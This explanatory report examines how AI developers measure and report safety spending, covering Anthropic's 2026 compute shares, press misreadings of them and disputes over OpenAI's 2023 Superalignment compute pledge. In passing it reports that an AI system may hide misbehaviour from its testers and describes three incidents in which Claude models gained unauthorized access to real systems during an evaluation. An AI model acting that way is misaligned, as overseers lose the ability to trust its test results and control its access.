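# How AI Developers Report Safety Spending, and How Readers Interpret It

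## What a safety spending figure is and what it can show

Safety spending is the money, computing power or staff time that a developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assigns to making its systems safe. Developers also use these resources to build more capable models, run them for customers and sell them. Safety spending covers work such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon, research into how a model arrives at its answers, and software that monitors for misuse once customers have access.

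A few developers publish safety spending figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged in 2023 to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to one safety programme. Aditya Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave about 6% of its research computing power to safety work in a sample week of July 2026. These percentages are not comparable, because OpenAI promised a share of a stock of chips over several years, while Anthropic reported a share of one week's research use. Neither percentage measures how safe the company's models are.

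### Money, computing power and staff

A money figure counts dollars spent on anything, including salaries, chips and contracts with outside testers. A compute figure counts the use of specialised chips, usually in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). A developer with several kinds of chip first has to convert their use into a common unit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for checking how AI companies use their chips, suggests "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A staff figure counts either people or their hours. An engineer who spends every Friday on safety adds a fifth of a full-time worker to a count of hours, but either one person or nobody to a count of people.

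*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats researcher headcount, researchers' time, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending as separate metrics of how far AI has taken over the work of AI research. It argues that no single metric tracks this perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. The same is largely true of safety spending, as the example of an invented company with costs of $10 billion a year shows. In the table, "research compute" means computing power used to develop models, not to serve customers.

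| Invented company, year one | Total | Of which safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5,000m | $300m | 6% |
| Research staff | $600m (1,000 people) | $90m (150 people) | 15% |
| Compute for serving customers | $2,500m | $0 | 0% |
| Everything else | $1,900m | $10m (outside testers) | 0.5% |
| All costs | $10,000m | $400m | 4% |

The company can truthfully announce that it spends 4%, 6% or 15% on safety. The staff share is the highest because its safety researchers use less computing power than their colleagues, about $2 million per person compared with $5.5 million. The same is probably true at real companies. *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (Infobae, 2026) reported Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. So a compute share well below the staff share may reflect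 the kind of work involved more than how highly the company prioritizes it.

The three shares can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that in year two the company doubles its research compute to $10 billion, leaves safety compute at $300 million, and moves 50 more researchers to safety. Safety's share of staff rises from 15% to 20%, while its share of research compute halves to 3%. Safety spending rises from $400 million to $430 million but falls from 4% to 2.9% of all costs. Doubling research compute is, if anything, a modest assumption. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even a fast-growing safety budget could shrink as a share of compute spending that grows at that rate.

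### Input, output and outcome

All of these figures measure inputs, which are the resources a company puts in. Outputs are what the spending produces, such as tests, papers and safeguards. Outcomes are the resulting changes in the world, which for safety means less harm or a lower risk of it. For example, a company might assign twenty people and a million GPU-hours to biological misuse (input), and those people might build a filter that blocks requests for help with pathogens (output). The outcome would be that fewer people get such help, from this model or any other. Concluding from the twenty people that the world is safer requires separate assumptions about what they produced and whether it reduced harm.

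An input produces an output only if the resources reach the work and the work goes well. Chips can sit idle, and a team can spend a year on a method that fails. Chan and colleagues make a related point about oversight of AI research, meaning people's understanding of the research process and their informed control over it. They argue that a company with oversight capacity, which includes expertise and monitoring tools, may still forgo oversight because of cost or negligence.

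The step from output to outcome is harder. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that cyberdefenders directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. This is a benefit of using the model rather than a product of Anthropic's safety budget, but the same difficulty applies. The 33,000 is a count of output. To estimate the outcome, one would have to know how many of the flaws were repaired, how many of them attackers would otherwise have found, and how much damage those attackers would have done. The last two concern events that did not happen, so a company cannot determine them by counting, however carefully.

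Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If more capable models raise the need faster than a company raises its effort, the gap widens even in a year when every input figure goes up. Chan and colleagues add that progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability, partly because an AI system may hide its misbehaviour from the people testing it. Output measures such as test results can therefore look good because the safety work failed.

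Economists who estimate how safety spending affects risk have to assume how one leads to the other, and their results depend heavily on that assumption. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the later hazard of a catastrophe. Gan also has to choose how likely a catastrophe would be if development ran at full speed, a probability that nobody has been able to measure. If it is 75%, shifting compute from customers to safety research, most of it early, lowers it by 24 percentage points, to 51%. If it is 25%, the same kind of shift lowers it by 11 points, to 14%. Gan states these assumptions and varies them, but a newspaper reader who concludes that more compute for safety means less risk makes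 a similar assumption without noticing it.

### What an input figure can support

An input figure is decent evidence about priorities because computing power is scarce. Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In that situation, the company could have sold each hour of chip time it gives to a safety experiment, or used it to train its next model. Managers have to give up those uses to run the experiment, a tradeoff that a mission statement doesn't require.

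Input figures can also show change over time if the company keeps its definition of safety fixed. If it counted the same activities as safety in two successive years and measured them against the same total, a rise from 6% to 9% of research compute is a real shift in how it uses its chips. But relabelling existing work as safety could produce the same rise without any such shift.

On their own, these figures cannot establish how safe the models are. A company with a weak model that few people use could spend 1% on safety and pose less danger than a company that spends 20% while building the most capable system in the world. Low figures are perhaps a little more informative than high ones, because a company that assigns almost no compute to safety cannot be running large safety experiments. But it may still take precautions that cost little or never appear as spending. According to The Indian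 Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay loses time and revenue but would add nothing to the company's safety spending, though it may have done more for safety than many experiments that are counted.

### Four groups of readers

How much these limits matter depends on what the reader has to decide. A donor, meaning a foundation or person who pays for safety research outside the companies, needs to know what one more dollar would achieve and which problems lack funding. A company-wide total is of little use for this. If the invented company spends almost all of its $400 million on testing its own products before release, a research question that no product depends on may have no funding at all, and the donor couldn't tell from the total. A breakdown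 by topic would help far more.

A regulator has to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate for the danger its models pose. Spending 4% on safety may be enough for one model but recklessly low for the next. Regulators may, however, be able to see figures that companies would not publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and they list the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending among the promising data to collect.

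Investors value a company partly by its costs and risks, and to them safety spending is a cost today and possibly insurance against a much larger cost later. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of the risks listed in a draft of the prospectus, including uncertainty over how Anthropic will prevent its models from causing harm and protect itself from the liabilities. Thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down to investors its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Whether or not that is fair, a developer has a reason to describe its safety budget as large to one audience and modest to another.

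Members of the public decide whom to trust when they choose a chatbot, weigh a company's claims in a political argument, or consider whether to back a new law. They have the least time to study a figure and no way to check it. Anthropic says it released its compute shares with the public, governments and other third parties in mind. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it argues that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such metrics.

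### Where safety sits in a developer's costs

Investors might look for safety spending in a company's accounts. The research organisation Epoch AI has broken down the costs of three developers for which it could find data. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, come from financial documents the companies had to release.

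| Costs in $ millions (share of total) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included in staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
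| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute makes up more than half of the costs at each company. There is no line for safety at any of them.

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". It calculated total spending by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion, and estimated the cost of serving customers from a reported profit margin. Anthropic's own figures were higher. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, based on a prospectus seen before publication, gives operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Compute is therefore 58% of the total, compared with 70% in Epoch AI's estimate, and other spending is $5.3 billion rather than $2.9 billion. The higher total would also change any outside estimate of the share spent on safety. A $400 million safety budget, for example, would be 4.1% of Epoch AI's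 total but 3.2% of the prospectus total.

The newer accounts do not list safety spending separately either. For the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware lists the filing's three main costs as running Claude for paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Of the $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure costs, $2.38 billion went to serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

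R&D itself covers many kinds of work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other work. Some of that was presumably safety research, but outsiders can't tell how much.

Dean and Larsen sketch what a published breakdown of compute could look like, with made-up percentages: 64% for R&D that advances capabilities, 19% for serving customers, 4% for R&D that does not advance capabilities, 4% for the classifiers that check for misuse, and 7% idle. Safety has no single line in this breakdown. The classifiers run alongside the service to customers, and safety research falls under R&D. Dean and Larsen define the second R&D category by its lack of effect on capabilities, which is not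 quite the same as being for safety. In a full account of money, safety researchers' salaries would be in the payroll and outside testers' fees somewhere under other costs. To produce one figure for safety spending, somebody at the company has to go through all of these lines and decide, job by job, how much of each to count.

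## Deciding what counts as safety work

To report one figure for safety spending, a company has to define safety work, sort its projects by that definition, decide how to count work that advances both safety and capability, and pick a period to measure. Each choice affects how much spending counts as safety, so two companies doing identical work can honestly publish quite different figures.

### Defining safety by team, purpose or effect

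The easiest method is to count everything the company's safety teams use as safety spending. This needs no new records, because the payroll already shows who works where, but the total depends on how the company divides its staff into teams. Anthropic's research page lists an Alignment team, which studies the risks of AI models and ways to make them behave well, an Interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally, and an Economic Research team, which studies how AI is changing work and productivity. Most readers would accept alignment as safety work. Economic research is more doubtful, since job losses may be a harm from AI but studying them does not make a model safe. Counting by team also misses safety work done by other teams. If an engineer on a product team spends a month fixing a fault that made the model deceive its users, that month is not counted.

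A company can instead classify projects by purpose, counting any that it started to reduce harm. By this rule, the engineer's month counts. But a company can easily claim a safety purpose, and most projects have several purposes. Anthropic describes its Alignment team as developing ways to ensure that future models "remain helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness is plainly a safety aim, but customers pay for helpfulness, so the team's work also has a commercial purpose.

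The remaining option is to classify work by its effect, whatever its motive. Dean and Larsen apply this strictly, counting computing power as capability compute if the work has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Effects are harder to fake than purposes, but someone has to judge them, often before the work has produced anything. A researcher studying why models produce made-up facts can't know in advance whether the answer will also help to build a stronger model.

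How strictly to define safety work depends on what the definition is for. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define capability work to support "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, in this case by limiting the compute that companies use for it. Under such a limit, mistakenly exempting capability work does more harm than mistakenly limiting safety work, so they prefer to count doubtful work as capability work. They note that the simplest definition meeting all their requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they look for a narrower one, partly because they think companies should be free to use their remaining compute on safety.

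A donor looking for neglected research would want nearly the opposite. If the company classes a half-finished safety project as capability because it might have side effects, the donor may pay for the same work again. Westover and Sheffield think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to identify exactly which activities will improve capability, and they ask only that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply the line they draw.

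### Sorting projects and computing jobs

Once the company has a definition, it has to apply it to thousands of pieces of work. For staff time, it can ask people how they divide their weeks among projects, but for compute it needs a log. Dean and Larsen want the log to have an entry for each research job that records its owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. If an AI agent (a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself, such as writing and running an experiment) started the job, the entry would link to that agent. It would also link to any further jobs and agents that the job started. A mixture of AI classifiers and people would then sort the entries.

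The links between jobs are important because it is hard to tell what a job is for from its name alone. A job labelled "evals" might test whether a model can help with a bioweapon, or it might be a routine check on whether the next product writes better code. An agent assigned to safety work may also start a training job whose result another team uses.

The total also depends on whether a company classifies whole projects or individual jobs. Suppose a project uses 100 units of compute, 55 on safety tests and 45 on improving the model. If the company sorts whole projects by their main aim, it records 100 units of safety work. If it sorts job by job, it records 55. Sorting by project can also undercount safety work, because it leaves out small safety studies inside large capability projects.

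AI models can do much of this sorting. Anthropic used Claude to sort tasks for a different measure, the share of its research that Claude leads. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Sorting tasks into safety and capability by the same procedure would be quick and consistent. But if the model classified tasks as safety too readily, it would do so throughout and inflate the whole figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges a risk in having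 AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

### The hard categories

Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and easier to sell. A model that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company with no interest in safety would pay for most of this training anyway. The training can also make a model less safe, because the model will follow a criminal's instructions better too unless it also learns to refuse some of them. Few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses their requests, so training it to refuse is much easier to justify as safety spending.

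Security spending is also hard to classify. Guarding the files that contain a trained model keeps a powerful system away from thieves who would misuse it, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, as any business would. Other security work contains the company's own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment let the models reach the internet. Work to prevent a repeat protects strangers from the developer's models, so there is a good case for calling it safety work even if a security engineer does it. A company that books all security under safety will still report far more safety spending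 than one that books it all under IT.

Monitoring combines research with running costs. Building a classifier that checks for misuse is a research project that ends, but the expense of running it on every customer's request grows with the number of customers. In Dean and Larsen's made-up breakdown, 64% of compute goes to capability R&D, 4% to other R&D and 4% to classifiers. If all of that other R&D is safety research, safety's share of R&D compute is 5.9%. Adding the classifiers to both the safety amount and the total raises the share to 11.1% without any change in the company's work.

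Content moderation covers the filters and staff that deal with harassment, fraud and illegal images. These harms are real, and a developer can reasonably count preventing them as safety work. But many readers of AI news take "safety" to mean preventing a catastrophe. If a company employs 300 moderators and 20 people who study whether its models deceive their makers, reporting 320 safety staff would badly mislead those readers.

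Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are perhaps the hardest case. A test of whether a model can break into a network measures both danger and progress. Infobae reports that Anthropic counts evaluations as safety work, along with alignment and interpretability. The case for doing so is strongest when a worrying result would delay or change a release. If engineers use the same test to choose the better of two training methods, it belongs with capability research, even though the computing cost is the same. So the company would have to record how it used the result as well as which test it ran. The evaluation that let Claude models into other people's systems also shows that work can qualify as safety by any sensible definition and still cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

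### The safetywashing argument

Test scores can also mislead when a company uses them to show that its safety work succeeded. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, with the same models' general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. On many of the safety benchmarks, scores correlated strongly with general capability and training compute. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains in capability as gains in safety.

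The argument applies to budgets too. Suppose a company trains a larger model and its score on a test of truthful answers rises from 60 to 75. The company could say that the training run improved safety and count part of its cost as safety spending. Since many safety scores rise as models get larger, the same reasoning would let the company count much of its R&D budget this way. Ren, Basart and colleagues propose defining safety research by goals that researchers can empirically separate from general progress in capability. Under that definition, work qualifies if it improves something that greater capability alone would not.

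Their evidence is a correlation across models that existed by 2024, and later models may differ, especially if their developers trained them for a particular safety property. The correlation also doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since a model that gives fewer wrong medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer to consult. Still, if a score would have risen without any safety work, its rise is no evidence that the safety budget achieved anything.

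The proposed definition is also hard to use in accounting, because a company has to classify its spending when it spends, before the benchmark scores are available. Later proposals look at the work directly. Dean and Larsen, like Westover and Sheffield, judge an activity by whether it advances capability, and a benchmark score is at most one piece of evidence about that. Chan and colleagues consider a related question, whether automating AI research speeds up capability more than safety. Answering this requires a measure of safety progress that doesn't simply rise with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues described this measurement problem in 2024, and sorting research jobs more carefully doesn't solve it.

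### Mixed-purpose work

Many projects serve both safety and capability, so a company needs a rule for classifying them. For example, a hypothetical company might use 1,000 units of research compute, with 60 going to safety, 900 to capability and 40 to mixed-purpose work.

| Rule for the 40 mixed units | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as capability | 60 | 6% |
| Split them evenly | 80 | 8% |
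| Count them as safety | 100 | 10% |

All three shares describe the same work, so a developer that changed its counting rule from one year to the next could report a rise from 6% to 10% without reassigning any chips.

An even split is arbitrary, since a project that advances both aims may not advance them equally. The company could instead ask its researchers to estimate the proportions for each project. That might be more accurate, but people who want a high safety figure would have hundreds of small chances to raise it.

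Counting mixed work as capability, which seems the most cautious choice, gives a minimum only if the other 60 units are purely safety work. Suppose that 20 of them went to projects aimed mainly at safety that also made the model somewhat more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, which counts work with any capability benefit as capability, those 20 units would count as capability too, and the safety share would fall to 4%. A company that counts only evenly balanced projects as capability would still report 6%. It could call both its rule and its figure conservative, and a reader who assumed the stricter rule would be misled.

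The amount of mixed work matters at least as much as the rule for counting it. With 40 mixed units, the safety share is 6% or 10%, depending on the rule. With 300 mixed units and 640 for capability, it is 6% or 36%. A reader who knows the rule but not the amount can tell whether the figure is likely to be high or low, but not by how much.

### The period

Safety's share of research compute can change even when the amount it receives stays the same, because training a large model can occupy a great many chips for weeks. Suppose a company gives safety 60 units of compute every week. In an ordinary week, it uses 940 units for capability, so safety's share is 6%. During a large training run, capability use rises to 1,940 units and safety's share falls to 3%. In a quiet week between runs, capability use drops to 440 units and safety's share rises to 12%.

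A single week can therefore be typical or very unusual, and outsiders can't tell which. The company might also choose the week after seeing the results. A longer period removes most of this problem. Over three ordinary weeks and one week of heavy training, the invented company's share is 240 units out of 5,000, or 4.8%. Choosing the weeks at random in advance would also help, and would take less work than sorting a whole year of jobs.

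### Anthropic's figures of September 2026

Anthropic had to make all of these choices for the compute figures it published on 17 September 2026, alongside measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its agents. In the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D went to safety work. For AI-led research, meaning R&D that AI agents direct, the safety share was about 12%.

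If AI-led research is part of all AI R&D, the two shares together limit how large that part can be. Multiplying 12% by the AI-led part gives the safety work done under AI direction, which can't exceed the 6% total. So AI-led research can have used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If it used a quarter, it would account for 3 of the 6 percentage points, and safety's share of the remaining research would be 4%. (The finding that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August can't settle the matter, because it is a share of work rather than of compute.)

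The safety share was therefore higher where AI agents directed the research. This may be because people direct the biggest training runs, which would increase the total compute for human-led research and lower its safety share. It may also be because much safety research consists of small experiments that agents can handle. Neither explanation would mean that automation favours safety. About 88% of the compute in AI-led research still went to other work, and Chan and colleagues want to compare rates of progress, which shares of compute don't measure.

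Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because, according to Soni's report for Reuters, it counted compute towards capability when the work advanced safety and capability equally. 凤凰网 adds that the figures exclude the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers. Both choices lower the figures. But if Soni's wording is exact, the rule on mixed work covers only evenly balanced projects. A project that leaned towards safety could count in full, including the part that made models more capable, so the 6% might be too high by Dean and Larsen's stricter test. 凤凰网 describes a broader rule, under which Anthropic excluded from the safety total any work that advanced both aims. In that case, the 6% would be much closer to a true minimum.

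Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute applies to both figures, and Business Today notes that some of this research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The caution is fair, but readers still can't tell how large the rest of the effort is, because a 6% compute share is consistent with either a very large safety staff or a small one.

The July figure may also not represent later months, because the week measured ended before Anthropic reported the three incidents of unauthorized access on 30 July and before its 31 August post on improving alignment and security. If those events led Anthropic to move chips to safety work, the figure would be too low for the autumn. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes that still lack a common method across companies.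 *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular, audited reports of compute allocation.

### How the press reported the figures

News organisations disagreed about what the 12% was. Soni wrote that the safety share was 6% for AI research overall, "rising to 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself". Business Today, Infobae and 凤凰网 reported the same, as did Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an Israeli report that states what each percentage is a share of. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* described the 12% as the share of research compute used by AI-led research, whether or not that research was on safety.

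Soni's reading is right. Agreement among five reports in four languages is good evidence of what Anthropic published, but not of whether its figures are accurate, since all five rely on the same post. Anthropic's explanation of why its estimates are conservative also supports Soni's reading. Counting mixed work as capability lowers a safety share but doesn't change how much compute AI agents use, so the explanation would make no sense for the 12% if that figure measured the agents' use.

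The mistake is understandable, because "safety's share of the compute for AI-driven AI R&D" contains two categories and a hurried reader can drop one. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting the share available to AI research agents, so a reader might expect one number for each. The error turns a statement about how much of AI-led research is safety work into one about how far AI has taken over research.

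Bloomberg made a different mistake in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, where Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went toward "safety monitoring". Scripps News published almost the same sentence in the present tense, which made a one-week sample sound like a standing policy.

This version wrongly treats 6% and 12% as the ends of a range, when each is a share of a different total. It also wrongly uses the word "monitoring". Anthropic was describing safety research such as alignment and interpretability, and it had excluded the compute for its classifiers. The word may have come from another part of the same post, where Anthropic described the monitors that screen its agents' actions. These monitors checked more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000,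 while a separate system marked around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. A reporter summarising both parts in a few lines could easily merge them.

The most serious error is replacing research compute with all computing resources, which also include the chips that serve customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. If all $5.93 billion was research compute, 6% of it would be about $356 million, or 4% of the total bill. The 4% is approximate because it combines one week of chip use with half a year of costs, but it is well below the bottom of Bloomberg's range.

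## Percentages, totals and pledges

To convert a percentage into an amount, a reader needs to know the total and the period it covers. Anthropic's 6% was a share of one week's research compute. If research uses about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, as Tom's Hardware's estimate implies, 6% of all its compute for a year would be nearly eighty times that amount.

A pledge is harder to interpret than a report of past use because the total can still change before the company delivers, and at AI developers it changes fast. OpenAI made the best-known such pledge in 2023, and more than three years later people still disagree about what it promised.

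### The wording of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, a blog post of 5 July 2023, announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

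OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so chips it bought later don't enlarge the pledge. But OpenAI gave no amount in the post, and "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. For a company with 40 chips running and 60 on order, 20% would be 20 chips if orders count and 8 if they don't.

"Over the next four years" sets an end date of July 2027 but no schedule. OpenAI could have met the pledge as worded by providing the compute immediately, in equal parts, or almost entirely in the last year.

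OpenAI also didn't make clear who would receive the compute. In the post's summary, it wrote in a single sentence that it was starting the team and dedicating the 20% "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. But further down, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also wrote that the new team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and other risks.

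OpenAI had a reason to promise chips rather than staff. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The plan would need most of its chips after the automated researcher existed, so a slow start would be less suspicious than in an ordinary research programme.

Press reports often left out the July 2023 baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept it, describing the pledge as 20% of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post referred to the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases. Shapira's opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's compute resources, all of it for the new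 team. Leike also left out the baseline in a tweet, quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

### Twenty, eighty or eight hundred units

How much the baseline matters depends on how fast the company grows. Imagine a developer whose chips can do 100 units of computing in the first year after its pledge, and whose fleet of chips triples every year. The fleet then supplies 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 over the four years. (The tripling is invented, but Josh You puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at a factor of four a year.)

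| What "20%" means | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first fleet's yearly output, once, in equal parts | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first fleet's yearly output, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of each year's fleet | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The largest amount is forty times the smallest. Most people who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" probably imagined something like the 800 units, but the words "secured to date" rule that out.

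Choosing between 20 and 80 is harder. If "compute" means chips, then setting aside a fifth of them for four years gives 80 units. If it means an amount of computing that safety researchers will use up over four years, the pledge comes to 20. The first reading seems more natural, since companies secure chips and data centres, but nothing in OpenAI's post rules out the second.

Even if a developer fully kept the 80-unit pledge, safety's share of its compute could fall from 20% to under 1%. The 20 units that safety receives in year four are a fifth of the original fleet but only 0.7% of the fleet at that point.

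A pledge with a fixed total and no schedule also gives a fast-growing developer a strong reason to wait. Delivering all 20 units in year one would take a fifth of the developer's chips away from other work, while delivering them in year four would take less than 1%. If the developer waits, safety researchers who need the compute early can't object that it has broken its pledge.

### Fortune's report that the team never got it

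Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team, which was down to about 25 members. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Kahn cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

One of them told Kahn that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team that was supposed to use the compute knew no more than the public about whether it would get "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the invented fleet, the first option comes to 80 units and each of the others to 20.

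Kahn's account also suggests how such a pledge can fail inside a company. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so the team had to compete repeatedly for compute that had been pledged over four years, and it got far less than it expected. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

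The sources said only Sutskever had enough influence to argue for the team's allocation. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the vote. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said the team had faced it from the start.

All of these people spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing shares in the company, and they knew more about the team's needs than about the company's other commitments. Still, several of them agreed on the central claim, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's posts. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and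 described an approach based on rigorous testing and tight feedback.

Whether the shortfall broke the pledge depends again on what the 20% meant. The team existed for about ten months. In the invented fleet, it would have been due nearly 17 units by then under the 80-unit version, if the compute was meant for the team alone. Under the 20-unit version, delivered in equal parts, it would have been due about 4, which is also far below 20% of the first fleet. Kahn's evidence that OpenAI broke the pledge is strong under the 80-unit version and much weaker under the 20-unit version. Quartz, which retold his story, described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power over four years, so its readers would have judged the shortfall against a much larger promise than OpenAI had made.

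### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI with questions about safety, including whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it had committed to allocate at least 20% of "the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment, which it continued to uphold, had always been intended for safety efforts across the company rather than for a specific team. Altman made the same claim on social media.

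Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting the promise. They pointed out that it had announced the compute together with the Superalignment team, and that people inside and outside the company had understood the two as linked.

OpenAI has the better argument about whether it pledged the compute to a particular team, because its 2023 post dedicated the compute to a problem and said that many teams would contribute. But that problem was superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI had expressly distinguished from existing work on the safety of current models. Widening the commitment to "AI safety" therefore changed it and made it much easier to meet. If a developer with 100 units of compute already uses 10 a year to test its products for ordinary misuse, counting that work would deliver 20 units in two years without giving researchers on superintelligence any more compute.

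The reply also did little to clarify the baseline. The senators had asked about OpenAI's computing resources in general, and OpenAI answered about those it "had secured" by July 2023. The tense implies that chips secured later don't count. OpenAI could have said so in a sentence, which would have told the senators that the commitment was far smaller than the one they had asked about. The original four years had also become "a multi-year period", with no end date.

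OpenAI's reply and Fortune's report could both be true, because a company can give one team too little compute while devoting a lot to safety elsewhere. To check, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, how much it has used for safety since then, and what work it counted as safety. OpenAI's answer on the pledge included none of this information.

### The New Yorker's 1 to 2%

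In April 2026, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the Superalignment team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This figure fits Fortune's account and is more precise than "never close to 20%", though both reports probably draw on people close to the same team.

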